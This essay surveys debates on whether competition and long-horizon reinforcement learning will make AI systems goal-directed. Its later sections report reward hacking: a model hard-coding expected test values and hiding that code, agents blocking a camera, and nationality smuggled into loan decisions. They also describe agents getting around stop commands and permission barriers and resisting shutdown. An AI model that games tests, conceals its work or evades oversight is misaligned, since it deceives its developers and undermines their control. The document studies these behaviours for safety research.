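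*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* tries to save the idea by calling a system goal-directed if treating it as a maximizer is the most efficient way to predict it. A strong chess program qualifies, because almost anyone can predict its next move better by asking what would help it win than by working through its code. For the twitching robot, a program that repeatedly prints "twitch" predicts just as well as one that models the whole world and a utility function, and it is far shorter, so the robot isn't goal-directed. Shah replied that this test is too broad, since many of his relatives understand their laptops best as pursuing goals, and nobody should worry about the laptops. His example works against a test based on what a particular person finds convenient. It is weaker against the comment's other version, which is based on the shortest program that predicts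 the behavior, because that program's length doesn't depend on how much his relatives know about computers. But we can apply either version only to a system whose behavior somebody has observed, so we can't use the test to predict which systems competition will produce.

### Grace's reply

Grace accepted that Shah's construction is logically possible but denied that this is what matters. A force can make some behavior much more common without making any behavior impossible. If coherence pressure turned most twitching robots into robots that collect money, that would matter a great deal, even though a twitching robot could still count as coherent.

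She also argued that an agent can look coherent from outside without being coherent. Her example is an assistant program that buys its owner a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, then takes a $1 discount for going only in the evenings. The owner now pays $6 for less than she had for $5. An observer can invent a utility function that makes this sequence ideal. But if the program actually values having a membership, having a better one and saving money, and weighs these differently in each comparison, it is wasting money by its own standards. That is a reason to change it, even if a utility function fits its behavior.

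Grace describes three ways that reason could lead to a change. The program might notice the problem and revise its own preferences. Its makers might redesign it, or train many versions and keep those that waste less. Or consistent programs might win contests against inconsistent ones, leaving fewer inconsistent ones over time.

Grace expects these changes to favor goal-directedness. If they went in arbitrary directions, they wouldn't matter for safety. An agent that trades anywhere from ten to fifteen blue balls for a red one will probably settle on a fixed rate of about twelve. It is much less likely to develop a strong preference for one particular sequence of trades. With a fixed rate, it will waste less and get more of what it already wanted. She compares an inconsistent agent to a car whose two occupants take turns driving toward different places, when either of them alone would get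 further.

She qualifies the argument substantially. She doesn't know how strong the force is, and hundreds of thousands of years of evolution and culture haven't made people coherent. Her example is the Allais paradox. Many people prefer $1 million for certain to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of the same people prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. The second pair is the first pair with an 89% chance of $1 million removed from each option. If getting nothing has a utility of 0, the first choice implies that 0.11 × U($1 million) is greater than 0.10 × U($5 million), and the second implies the reverse. No utility function fits both choices, yet people who make them run companies and armies.

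Grace adds that a machine may have no preferences to reform, and that designers have sometimes quickly achieved what took evolution ages, so the human record isn't a reliable guide to machines.

A more important limit here is that Grace worked out only the first route, self-reform, while the argument from competition depends on the other two. She wrote that she expected those to be similar but hadn't thought them through.

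The first route, in which the agent reforms itself, is also demanding. According to AI Impacts, the purchasing agent would have to detect the circle, which could be hard if its preferences are spread across many habits. The loss would have to be large enough to get its attention. The agent would then have to treat the loss as a reason to change, rather than conclude that every swap was an improvement worth the money, and it would have to be able to change its own preferences. AI Impacts concludes that the pressure exists but may act "so weakly as to be often irrelevant".

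An agent's makers can detect and repair inconsistent preferences themselves, but they have no particular interest in coherence. They want an agent that does what they would have done. An agent that always pays up to $15 for a red ball on Tuesdays and $10 on other days is coherent, but its owner will still want it fixed if she would never pay more than $12. If her own preferences are circular, an agent that follows them faithfully will have the same circular preferences.

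Shah and Grace agreed on more than the titles of their posts suggest. In a discussion under Grace's post, Shah accepted that the argument makes sense for a system that already cares about things to some degree, though he didn't know how strong the effect would be. He doubted the earlier inference that an intelligent system will care about things at all, and wasn't sure that GPT-3 did.

### Health points

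Richard Ngo, another safety researcher, disagreed with Grace about what the discussion was missing. He wrote that nobody had explained what it means for a real system to be an expected-utility maximizer, and that the discussion needed this rather than a better argument that AI will become one. Grace defines coherence by an agent's internal preferences, but she describes a preference as a tendency to favor certain outcomes across many circumstances. That is again a description of behavior, so Shah's objection still applies.

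He makes a comparison with video games, in which a character dies when its health points reach zero. One could prove theorems about health points, such as that having more is always better. Real people also die if they suffer enough damage, so health points correspond to something. But a surgeon who tried to build an artificial liver with as many health points as possible would learn nothing about cells or digestion.

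A reader replied that it would be a great step forward in medicine to prove that the best way to triage wounded patients uses something like health points. Ngo agreed that such a proof could help with triage, but said it still wouldn't help with building livers.

Both are right, and the difference between sorting and building matters for competition. A buyer comparing two purchasing agents only needs a rough overall measure of which one wastes less. The old rebuttals depend on predicting what an agent will do in a situation it has never met, such as an operator reaching for the off switch. That requires knowing how the agent makes decisions internally, which the rough measure doesn't show.

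### Refusing a bad trade without a complete ranking

In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley examined the mathematical results that writers on AI safety cite and found that none shows that an agent must either be representable as a maximizer or risk choosing something worse by its own standards. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem doesn't involve losses. "Dutch book" arguments do involve sure losses from sets of bets, but they constrain an agent's beliefs, not its preferences. The complete class theorem concerns strategies that are worse than some alternative, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences.

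Shah answered in the comments with a small theorem. Suppose an agent has a price for every swap, and no round trip earns a broker money. If the agent would pay $2 to go from A to B and $3 to go from B to C, it must demand at least $5 to go from C back to A, or the broker would profit from the round trip. Thornley accepted the proof but replied that it rules out only cyclic preferences, and that it assumes completeness by giving the agent a price for every swap. Shah agreed that it assumes completeness and thought the rest of the disagreement was mostly about words.

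An agent that always has to choose something can still violate completeness. Thornley tests for this by making one option slightly better. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of $10 will choose whichever pot gets an extra dollar. Someone who can't rank a Fabergé egg against a long-lost wedding album may still be unable to rank them if the egg comes with an extra dollar. This is a preferential gap, and an agent with even one isn't an expected-utility maximizer.

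The purchasing agent shows how such an agent might lose money. Let A be a contract with a fast supplier at $100 per delivery, A− the same contract at $101, and B a contract with a slower supplier that has a better safety record. The agent prefers A to A−, but it has no exchange rate between speed and safety, so it ranks B neither above nor below either of them. It starts with A. A broker offers B in exchange, and the agent may accept, since B isn't worse. The broker then offers A− for B, and the agent may accept again. If it accepts both trades, it pays $101 per delivery for the same service it had at $100.

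Thornley's solution is that the agent should never choose an option strictly worse than one it previously turned down. When the agent gave up A for B, it turned down A. A− is strictly worse than A, so the agent refuses it and keeps B. This refusal doesn't conflict with its preferences, because it never preferred A− to B. Thornley proves that the rule never forces an agent to act against a strict preference if the agent's strict preferences are transitive, it knows what offers are coming, and it can reason backward from the last one. An agent with circular preferences can also use memory to escape a pump, but at some point it has to refuse a swap it would prefer to make.

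This agent avoids every pump of this type but still isn't a utility maximizer. Suppose a utility function U described it. The agent is willing to take either A or B, so U(A) = U(B). It is also willing to take either A− or B when those are the first two options it sees, so U(A−) = U(B). Then U(A) would equal U(A−), but the agent prefers A to A−.

Gustafsson objected that once the agent holds B, it can no longer keep A. A− isn't worse than anything still on offer, so the agent has no reason to rule it out. His objection relies on *decision-tree separability*, the principle that a rational choice depends only on what can still happen, which he defends at length. He may be right about rationality, but market competition doesn't require agents to follow the principle, and an agent that remembers giving up A can refuse A− and avoid losing the dollar.

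Another reply, which holds only for a single run, is that an agent following Thornley's rule looks like a maximizer from outside. An observer who sees it trade A for B and refuse A− could conclude that it values B at least as much as A. But a second copy that starts with a choice between A− and B might take A−, so fixed values assigned after watching the first copy would mispredict the second. The rule can also fail in practice when two copies work for the same company without sharing a record. One can trade A for B while the other trades B for A−, and the company loses the dollar. A shared log of rejected offers fixes this and is much easier than giving the agent a complete ranking of everything.

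One critic asked for an example of a capable, economically useful system that has incomplete preferences and doesn't look stupid. A travel agent program that asks the client whenever price and comfort conflict seems to qualify. It prefers the cheaper of two equally comfortable flights and the more comfortable of two equally priced ones. When one flight is cheaper and the other is more comfortable, it has no ranking of its own, and making either flight a dollar cheaper wouldn't give it one. Many customers would probably prefer a program that leaves that choice to them.

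### What consistency costs

The philosopher Adam Bales suspected that a money pump for completeness can succeed if the aim is to predict behavior rather than judge rationality, but he still rejected the overall argument. His first objection concerned continuity, for which nobody has produced a money pump that guarantees a loss. An agent that violates continuity might pay a penny to remove a 10% risk of disaster, and just as much to remove a 1% or 0.001% risk. That may be odd, but the agent gets a lower risk for its penny each time. Gustafsson's book also has only an "almost" money pump for continuity.

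Bales's more important point is that making an agent immune to money pumps has drawbacks as well as benefits, and that the drawbacks are probably larger. An inconsistency does no harm until somebody exploits it or events trigger it. To exploit the agent, the warehouse broker has to know its rule, control the leases and want the $3. Most people who take advantage of others don't need their victims to have inconsistent preferences. They lie, use force, or know more about the stock market. A perfectly coherent agent can still fall for a forged invoice, so a developer with a month to improve an agent might do better to work on detecting forgeries than on making its preferences consistent.

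Full consistency also takes a lot of computation. Fifty uncertain yes-or-no facts allow about a quadrillion combinations, and an agent that considered every combination before each decision would take too long to decide. Bales points out that an agent can use a less detailed model of the world or approximate the calculation, but these shortcuts have drawbacks too.

He also raises a difficulty for self-reform. Suppose an AI that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A designs its own successor. To make the successor consistent, it has to reverse one of these preferences, say the one for C over A. The successor will then pay to swap C for A, which the original regards as paying to make things worse. The original may therefore consider the repair worse than the inconsistency.

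Successful organizations tolerate inconsistent preferences. Suppose Alice, Bob and Carol sit on a company's board. Alice and Bob prefer plan X to Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X. Each member's preferences can be consistent, yet by majority vote the board prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. Companies face fierce competition and still decide by majority vote. Presumably these cycles rarely do much harm, or voting has advantages that outweigh the harm. A chair can also keep the board from going in circles by declining to reopen last month's decision.

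More intelligence might even make an agent's preferences less consistent. Bales cites findings that many animals come closer to satisfying the consistency conditions than people do, and suggests that this is because a mind that notices finer distinctions has more preferences to keep consistent. He presents this as only suggestive, but it counts against assuming that agents will become consistent just because they become more capable.

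He thinks developers' efforts and selection will still push AI toward behaving like a maximizer, but mainly in situations that come up often and where someone is likely to exploit inconsistent preferences. He also accepts Shah's point that this prediction has no content until we know something about what the system's utility function contains.

### What a market would charge for

Competition punishes agents for losing money, time and resources. Whether that is enough to remove an inconsistency depends on how often it causes a loss and how much it costs to fix. If the purchasing agent makes 1,000 leasing decisions a year and 2% of them end in a $3 loop, the company loses $60 a year, too little to justify paying an engineer to rebuild the agent. If a trading program makes a million decisions a day and one in a thousand loses $3, its owner loses $3,000 a day and will fix it quickly. Widely used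 AI models are probably closer to the trading program than their individual users would guess, because anyone who finds a way to exploit one customer's agent can try it on thousands of others running the same model.

But the easiest repair is often a patch. For example, the company could forbid the agent to take back a lease it gave up in the past year. This stops the broker from exploiting the agent's circular preferences but doesn't change them. After enough such patches, the agent no longer loses money to anyone it is likely to meet, even though it is still a collection of habits, with a few more added.

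The defenders' argument from missed gains is stronger than their argument from money pumps. Suppose an agent has no exchange rate between cost and delivery time, and accepts a change only if neither gets worse. One supplier offers to save it $1,000 if deliveries take an hour longer. Another offers to cut ten hours for $100. The agent refuses both. A rival that accepts both saves $900 and nine hours, so the agent falls behind even though no one has exploited it.

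Avoiding missed gains doesn't require a complete ranking either. An agent that looks at the two offers together sees that the package is better in both respects and accepts it. It behaves as if an hour were worth somewhere between $10 and $1,000, but it doesn't have to pick a number. That range narrows as the agent makes more trades, however. If an agent gives up an hour to save $20 in one place and refuses to give up an hour to save $50 in another, it could reverse both decisions and have $30 more for the same delivery time. A company that makes thousands of such trades therefore has an incentive to use one exchange rate for all of them. This pressure exists even when no one is exploiting the agent, and it gets stronger as agents handle more decisions.

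Competitive pressure also works only on things that the agent often trades off and that somebody measures, such as cost, delivery time, computing time and the number of bugs in a program. In these areas, the theory gives good reason to expect competing agents to become more consistent, and the defenders can fairly claim that part of the second step. The theory doesn't predict how fast this will happen, and the pressure fades once removing the remaining waste would take more resources than it saves.

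Most of the second step is still unsupported, because the maximizer in the old rebuttals has a single ranking of all outcomes, including what happens after its task ends. A logistics company loses money if its agent values an hour at $20 in one city and $50 in another, but not if the agent has no settled preference about whether it will still be running next week. If agents do acquire such preferences, the most likely cause is how developers train them, since customers punishing waste would not produce them.

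## Whether training on long tasks produces lasting goals

If developers give agents preferences that extend beyond the current task, they will most likely do so by accident, through reinforcement learning on long tasks. Hardly anyone disputes that such training teaches models to persist, but people disagree about whether it also gives them goals they would keep pursuing after the task is over.

### From attempt to update

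The training repeats a cycle of four stages.

Training on long tasks starts with a *rollout*, in which the model attempts a task from beginning to end. In the coding experiments of *Li²SAO* (2026), each attempt runs in its own isolated copy of a software repository, and the model has up to 300 turns and one hour to read files, edit them and run commands.

When the attempt ends, a program or another model scores the result, and this score is the *reward*. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026) describes small models that plan trips with up to 60 tool calls each. A larger model converts the finished plan into structured data, and software checks it against common-sense and hard constraints.

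The training method then has to assign *credit* to the steps. A common method called GRPO does this crudely, by giving every step in an attempt the same credit. The model makes several attempts at the same task (eight in the trip-planning work), and GRPO compares each attempt's score with the group's average. If two attempts succeed and score 1, while six fail and score 0, the average is 0.25. Every step in a successful attempt then gets a credit of +0.75, and every step in a failed attempt gets −0.25, before some rescaling.

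Finally, in the *update*, the training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters so that steps with positive credit become slightly more likely and steps with negative credit slightly less likely.

A successful attempt may contain a pointless search, and the update makes that search more likely too. But pointless searches turn up about as often in failed attempts, so over thousands of tasks these adjustments roughly cancel out. What remains is whatever raises the chance of success, including steps that earned nothing at the time. In textbook terms, the training favors the action at step *i* with the highest expected value of

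*r*ᵢ + γ*r*ᵢ₊₁ + γ²*r*ᵢ₊₂ + … + γᵀ⁻ⁱ*r*ₜ,

where each *r* is the reward at one step, γ is a number up to 1 that can make later rewards count for less, and the last term is the reward at T, the final step of the attempt.

If all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, none differs from the average and the model learns nothing. Developers therefore need tasks near the limit of what the model can do, and harder ones as it improves.

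Published figures on how much training now works this way are scattered, but they suggest that the amount is large. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), a report on a leading open model, puts the reinforcement learning budget at over 10% of the cost of pretraining. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026) says that the model's post-training exceeded its pretraining, but post-training can include methods other than reinforcement learning. For the later Composer 2.5, Cursor gives a figure of 85% for additional training and reinforcement learning together. *GLM-5* (2026) reports more than 10,000 training environments built from real software engineering work, and the *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026) describes up to 32,000 environments running on about 400 machines. The large frontier run that OpenAI paused in the summer of 2026 and restarted on August 28 was a reinforcement learning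 run.

These are the companies' own numbers, and most don't separate long tasks from short ones such as math problems. A small experiment suggests that reinforcement learning's share of computing may keep growing. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) found that the best share for a model with 20 million parameters rose from 5% to 32% as the total computing budget grew. Frontier models are many thousands of times larger, so these percentages may not apply to them.

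### Why persistence pays

If a model gets each step of a task right 99% of the time, and a single uncorrected error ruins the result, it completes a 100-step task with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If it also notices and repairs 90% of its errors, only one step in a thousand goes permanently wrong, and the probability rises to 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90%.

| Steps in the task | Success without repair | Success if 90% of errors are repaired | Advantage of repair |
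|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 99% | 1.1× |
| 100 | 37% | 90% | 2.5× |
| 300 | 5% | 74% | 15× |

A model that repairs its errors does barely better than one that doesn't on a ten-step task, but it earns the reward 15 times as often on a 300-step task, so nearly all the positive credit goes to attempts that contain repairs. The calculation assumes that errors are independent and that repairs take no extra steps, and neither is quite true. For example, a model that misreads the task at the start will probably misread it again when it checks its work. But the advantage would still matter even if it were much smaller.

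To repair an error, a model has to compare what happened with what should have happened and then try something else. The same skill works on obstacles the model didn't cause. If a software library is missing, the model can install it or write the function itself. If a permission setting blocks a file, the model may still earn the reward by getting to the contents another way. The reward doesn't depend on whether an obstacle is accidental or deliberate unless the developer adds a penalty for getting around deliberate barriers or a reward for stopping at them.

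### Soares's argument

Nate Soares of MIRI argued in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (2023) that language models showed little sign of wanting things because they were still bad at long tasks. He called the lack of wanting and the poor performance on long tasks "two sides of the same coin". He was replying, in November 2023, to the many people who had concluded that language models don't want anything and were asking when those who had predicted goal-driven AI would admit their mistake.

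He says a system wants an outcome "in the behaviorist sense" if it brings that outcome about from many starting points and despite many obstacles. This definition makes no claim about feelings or inner workings. People don't say that a blender wants to blend apples, but they might if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, loaded itself with apples and plugged itself in. By this definition, a chess program wants checkmate because it gets there however its opponent plays.

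Soares argued that the world is large and full of surprises, so any long plan will go wrong somewhere. To reach a distant target, a system has to find a way past each setback and turn back toward the target instead of wandering off toward something new. He calls this behavior wanting, and he considered it almost a tautology that any system that succeeds at long tasks has it to some degree. The repair calculation shows how training could produce this behavior.

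Soares next claims that the target a system persistently pursues need not be the one its developers trained it on. This claim matters more for safety, and he admitted that he gave even less argument for it. Evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, but humans came to want good food, warm nights and the admiration of friends. These wants used to go along with having descendants, but the invention of birth control showed that people had never been pursuing descendants as such. Soares expects an AI to end up with a similar "tangled web of correlates" of its training target. Its developers might notice this only when the AI was already very good at getting past obstacles, and an attempt to shut it down would be another obstacle.

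In 2025, Soares and Yudkowsky made a more empirical version of the case in the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and its online supplement. The supplement's page *Aren't AIs just tools?* argues that developers grow models rather than craft them, so they can't just decide that a model will be a docile tool. It adds that as training makes AIs more effective, "they tend to get more driven". The main example is Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025. When the model couldn't make a program pass its tests properly, it sometimes wrote code that returned the values the tests expected, and users reported that it hid such code in other files. Neither Anthropic nor its customers had asked for this. According to the page, the model did this because training rewards any cheating that the graders miss.

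This supports the claim that a model can learn a target close to but different from the intended one, in this case passing tests instead of writing working programs. *SpecBench* (2026) reports a similar pattern in models that improve a piece of code over many rounds. The gap between the score visible to the model and a more accurate hidden score widened with each round. But all this cheating served the task at hand, and nobody has shown that Claude 3.7 Sonnet still aimed to pass those tests after the task ended.

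### Can a prompt change what it wants?

Paul Christiano, another safety researcher, objected in the comments that Soares had changed the meaning of "want" partway through his argument. If someone asks a language model how to achieve X, it suggests ways around the obstacles, so by Soares's definition it already wants X, and it will want Y when the next person asks for Y. The old warnings depend on people being unable to choose or test what a machine wants, but here a person can choose by changing the prompt.

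A defender of Soares answered that the post claimed only that wanting and the ability to do long tasks go together, and that whether people can see and control the wants is a separate question. This is a fair reading of the title, but the post's ending, in which the AI treats its makers as an obstacle, depends on the AI having wants that people can't control.

Christiano thought a system that earns high reward in many different situations is particularly likely to want reward itself, or something that consistently accompanied reward in training, so he didn't conclude that models are safe. He expected this tendency to grow with general competence and saw no special connection between it and long tasks.

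Alex Turner disputes the part about reward. His 2022 essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that reward is a number the training algorithm uses to determine which computations to strengthen, not a treat the model is trying to get, as people picture it. If a coding model is rewarded whenever its program passes the tests, the updates strengthen whatever happened in the successful attempts, such as reading the error message before editing or rerunning the tests after each change. The result could be a bundle of heuristics, with no part of the model representing reward as a goal.

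Turner's point is correct about the mechanism but less informative about the outcome. Training will also strengthen a habit of thinking about the grader if that habit helps, as it sometimes does. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on "verbalized metagaming", its term for a model reasoning in its written-out thoughts about how it will be graded or rewarded. Turner and Soares both deny that a model simply adopts the training target as its goal. Turner expects what the model learns instead to depend heavily on context, while Soares expects it to steer the same way in new situations.

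Other skeptics argue that the persistence comes from outside the model. An agent product usually combines a language model with ordinary software that keeps a plan, asks the model for the next step, carries it out and reports the result back. One commenter under Soares's post compared the model to a calculator inside a larger machine. The machine may pursue something even though the calculator has no preferences about anything beyond its own sums. He called such a model "goal agnostic", meaning roughly that it has no preferences about the outside world except those its input supplies. Similarly, an employee who only wants to satisfy her manager this week can contribute to a ten-year project because someone else keeps redirecting her.

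The same people said where their argument would fail. The commenter with the calculator excluded systems trained on rare and distant rewards from his definition. A skeptic who made the point about employees conceded that it would no longer hold if developers used a great deal of reinforcement learning and most of an agent's power came from that. This was hypothetical in 2023, but training budgets since then have made it much less so. Developers can still choose an agent's task with a prompt, but they can no longer be confident that all of its persistence comes from software they wrote.

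### Where the reward stops

The sum of rewards ends at T, when the attempt ends, so training doesn't directly favor or penalize caring about anything later. For example, one coding agent could care only about fixing the current bug, while another wants to control as many computers as possible in ten years' time and fixes bugs because developers keep models that fix bugs. If they fix the same bugs, they earn the same rewards, so the training updates can't favor one over the other. The second agent has to spend some effort connecting each bug to its plan, which might make it slightly worse at fixing them. That is only a weak reason to be confident that training won't produce such an agent, but we would also need to explain where its ten-year aim came from, and the reward doesn't explain that.

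An agent that pursues a goal only until its task ends can still cause trouble during the task. The machine in the off-switch calculation, for example, cared only about completing its task. Such an agent might work around a stop command at step 150 of 300 and then accept shutdown at step 301. But it would have no reason to hide copies of itself, behave well now to gain trust for later, or interfere with its successor's training, because the benefits would come only after the task.

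The difference between a goal that ends with the task and a lasting goal matters less as tasks get longer. An agent that will do anything to finish a one-hour job causes problems for only an hour. If a company gives it a six-month project, money, access and not being interrupted are useful to it for six months, so for most practical purposes it has a lasting goal.

### Training without looking ahead

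Developers might avoid much of this if a model could learn long tasks without receiving credit for distant results. In 2025 a team at Google DeepMind tested a method for doing so. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, called it myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. The training deletes every term after the first from the sum of rewards and adds an approval score *r*ᴬ, so that the model learns to maximize only

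*r*ᵢ + *r*ᴬᵢ.

The approval score comes from an overseer, either a person or another model, who judges how useful the step looks for the rest of the task. This judgment lets training take later steps into account without crediting a step for later rewards. A step that secretly sets up a trick therefore gets no extra reward if the trick later succeeds.

Farquhar and colleagues studied multi-step *reward hacking*, in which a model takes several steps to get a high score in a way its designers wouldn't want. They built three small environments and, in each, trained some agents with ordinary reinforcement learning and others with MONA.

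- **Writing tests, then code.** A Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and earned a reward if they were correct. It then wrote a program and earned a reward for passing them. Ordinary training taught it to write correct but trivial tests, for example ones that all had the same answer, and then to write code that passed them without solving the problem. With MONA it scored lower on its own tests but did better on a hidden set of good ones.
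- **Loan applications.** The same kind of model rewrote an application to leave out the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the rewritten text alone. The researchers had rigged the data so that nationality predicted the right answer perfectly, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. After ordinary training, the model smuggled nationality through in its tone. It described a Welsh applicant's finances favorably, and described identical finances with more doubt when the researchers changed "Welsh" to "English". With MONA, nationality made no difference to its decisions.
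- **A camera and two boxes.** A simple agent on a grid earned a point for pushing a box into a hole. A camera ended the game when it saw a box go in. An agent with a long optimization horizon learned to block the camera and push in both boxes, while the MONA agent pushed in one.

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports results from data the researchers released on a neural-network version of the camera game. The ordinary agent hacked 91.5% of the time, while the MONA agent never did and behaved as its designers intended 99.9% of the time.

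In the camera game, the researchers could move between the two methods by letting credit flow back over more or fewer steps. More steps made the hack more likely. But when the overseer's judgment was poor, the agent needed credit to flow back over some extra steps to do the task at all. Even when that judgment was very noisy, one setting worked well without hacking. The loan experiment showed that the protection is easily lost. The smuggling returned when the approval score came from letting a frozen copy of the model finish the task and grading the result. Approval has to depend on whether a step *looks* sensible, without using the actual outcome.

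MONA is a proof of concept, but its experiments were far from the long tasks at issue in the dispute about lasting goals. The language models had only two steps to learn, and the longer sequences came from a toy grid. Nobody has shown that approval alone can teach a model to do a 300-turn software job. Heath replaced the perfect overseer with one that had learned its judgments from examples, as any real overseer would have to, and saw no hacking in his best run. But the agent did the intended thing only 11.9% of the time. He trained for a few thousand steps at most, while the original used about a million, so the low rate probably reflects the short training more than the method.

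MONA also doesn't rule out long-range aims. Farquhar and colleagues point out that a model can behave consistently over a long stretch without any long-range reward, much as a model trained to predict one word at a time writes coherent paragraphs. If developers have given a model a character with its own aims, MONA removes the encouragement to pursue those aims over several steps, but not the aims themselves.

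### What the overseer can't foresee

MONA lowers performance because it tends to miss good ideas that nobody recognizes in advance. In 2016, AlphaGo's Move 37 against the champion Lee Sedol looked like a blunder to experts but turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues say MONA would have struggled to learn the move because the overseer would not have approved it. They don't recommend the method for current systems, whose mistakes people can still mostly catch and correct.

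Daniel Filan, who hosts the podcast AXRP (2025), thought the example of Move 37 overstated how much MONA gives up. When he interviewed David Lindner, one of the MONA researchers, he pointed out that Lee Sedol returned to the board and thought hard about the move instead of laughing at it. Many of the surprising openings that Go programs discovered also make sense to a strong player after about ten moves, in a game of around 200. If so, a version of MONA that rewards an action for its results up to ten steps later might keep most of the benefit.

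This drawback matters when companies compete. Where results can be measured reliably, as with a program that must run faster, a company using MONA is at a disadvantage against rivals that train on outcomes, whose models can learn moves no overseer would have approved. Where results are hard to measure, MONA may have the advantage. In the test-writing experiment, the MONA model produced better programs, even though the ordinary model scored higher. Competitive pressure toward long-range optimization is therefore probably strongest in work with easily checked results, which is also where developers find it easiest to build training environments.

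### What would tell the accounts apart

One commenter under Soares's post tried to turn the dispute into a bet. He gave 70% odds that by December 2025 an AI would write novels that judges preferred to a random bookstore novel at least half the time. If that happened, he was 85% confident that a system about as tool-like as GPT-4 could do it. Someone replied that the whole disagreement was about what "tool-like" means, which the first commenter hadn't defined. The evaluation group METR measures how long a task models can complete, but this doesn't settle the dispute either, because both sides expect models to complete long tasks.

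A better test would follow one model through its training on long tasks, saving a copy at intervals and putting each copy through the same situations. In one, the operator could replace the model's job with a conflicting one halfway through. Christiano's prompted wanting predicts that the model drops the old target at once, while Soares's account predicts that later copies put more and more effort into the old target or something else nobody requested. The researchers could also offer the model a trade that lowers its score a little in exchange for something useful only after the task ends, such as access that carries over to unrelated jobs. An agent that merely persists at its assigned task has no reason to accept. If later copies accept more often, and steer toward the same thing under different prompts, that would be strong evidence for lasting goals. If the copies get much better at long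 tasks while both the leftover effort and the acceptance rate stay near zero, Soares's correlation holds only for the harmless kind of wanting.

To find what causes lasting goals, the researchers would need to train a second model on approval alone until it did the tasks as well as the outcome-trained model. If only the outcome-trained model had lasting goals, distant rewards would be the likely cause, but if both models had them, the likely cause would be competence itself, as Christiano suspects. No one knows whether approval alone can train a frontier model to that level. As an inexpensive first test, Filan proposed training a Go program with a good amateur's judgment as its only source of approval and seeing how much better than the amateur it becomes.

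## The case that buyers want bounded and correctable systems

Developers test several versions of a model, sell only some, and keep improving the ones customers pay for. So even if training on long tasks sometimes produces lasting goals, buyers might reject the systems that have them. Skeptics of the argument from competition expect buyers to prefer *bounded* agents, whose owners limit their task, time, resources and permissions in advance. They also expect buyers to prefer *correctable* agents, which don't resist when the people in charge stop, change or redirect them. Defenders of the argument expect the same market to reward nearly the opposite traits.

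### Hendrycks's selection argument

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety makes the fullest case for the defenders' view in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). He takes three conditions from the biologist Richard Lewontin. Natural selection operates, with or without DNA, wherever individuals differ (variation), later versions resemble earlier ones (retention), and some variants spread faster than others (differential fitness). AI agents differ in their goals and planning ability, developers build new agents out of old ones, and customers adopt some more than others.

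Hendrycks expects the traits that spread to be bad for people. Suppose one company tells its agent never to break the law, while a rival tells its agent not to get caught. The rival's agent can do everything the law-abiding one can, and can also commit profitable crimes undetected, so it will generally earn more. Or suppose one agent is easy to switch off, while another is so entangled in a firm's operations that switching it off would stop the business. The firm will probably keep the entangled one. Hendrycks calls such traits selfish because they help an agent's information spread in ways that harm people, whether or not the agent intends this.

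The theory itself doesn't determine which traits win. Hendrycks relies on the Price equation, a general description of how a trait changes over time. If copies inherit the trait exactly, it reduces to

change in the average of *z* = Cov(*w*, *z*) / average of *w*,

where *z* measures the trait, *w* is the number of copies an agent leaves, and Cov is the covariance, which is positive when agents with more of the trait leave more copies. Suppose half of all agents stop when told (*z* = 1) and half don't (*z* = 0). If each agent that stops leaves 1.2 copies next year and each of the others leaves 1.0, the covariance is 0.05, the average of *w* is 1.1, and the share that stops rises from 50% to about 54.5%. After ten such years it is 86%. If we swap the two numbers, it falls to 14%. The equation works equally well for Hendrycks and for his critics, and what they disagree about is the sign of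 the covariance.

His argument also gives less support to the old rebuttals than its title suggests. In an appendix, he writes that an AI obsessed with making paperclips, the standard example of a maximizer, would not be very fit among rivals without such "senseless obsessions". He adds that seeking power or preserving itself can reduce an agent's fitness, since it might spread better by giving up resources to create other agents. So he predicts agents that are hard to get rid of, but not agents with a single ranking of all outcomes.

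### What firms actually copy

What the competition selects matters a good deal. Hendrycks names AI agents as the evolving unit. *Darwin's LLMs*, an essay on LessWrong, proposes that AI models either are or contain replicators, the biologist Richard Dawkins's word for anything that exists in copies. The unit could also be a product, a firm or a goal, and competition can have very different results for each.

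The web browser, one of Hendrycks's own examples, illustrates this. Internet Explorer lost its users to better browsers, and Microsoft issued the last version in 2022. Microsoft survived, and its replacement browser, Edge, runs on the same underlying technology as Chrome, made by its rival Google.

Something similar could easily happen with agents. If customers cancel an invoicing agent because it ignores stop commands, the vendor might put a permission filter around the same model and sell it under another name. The original product would be gone, but the model and any goal it had learned would still be in use. A vendor could also replace the model in a popular product without customers noticing, so the product would thrive while the old model's goals disappeared. A goal lasts only if firms reuse something that carries it, such as the model's parameters or a training environment that would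 produce the goal again. Buyers don't select for or against a goal that never affects behavior anyone notices.

So competition affects products most directly, and affects a model's goals only through behavior that customers or developers can observe. This weakens both Hendrycks's prediction that selfish goals will build up and the hope that the market will remove them.

### Dogs, airliners and diesel cars

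The philosophers Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine*, accept that AI development meets Lewontin's three conditions, but point out that dog breeding does too. Breeders let gentle dogs reproduce, and they kill or isolate dogs that bite, which over many generations makes dogs meek and obedient. Lewontin's conditions don't specify who does the selecting, which heavily affects the traits that emerge. GPT-5 exists because people decided to build and release it, not because GPT-4 copied itself in the wild and outcompeted its siblings.

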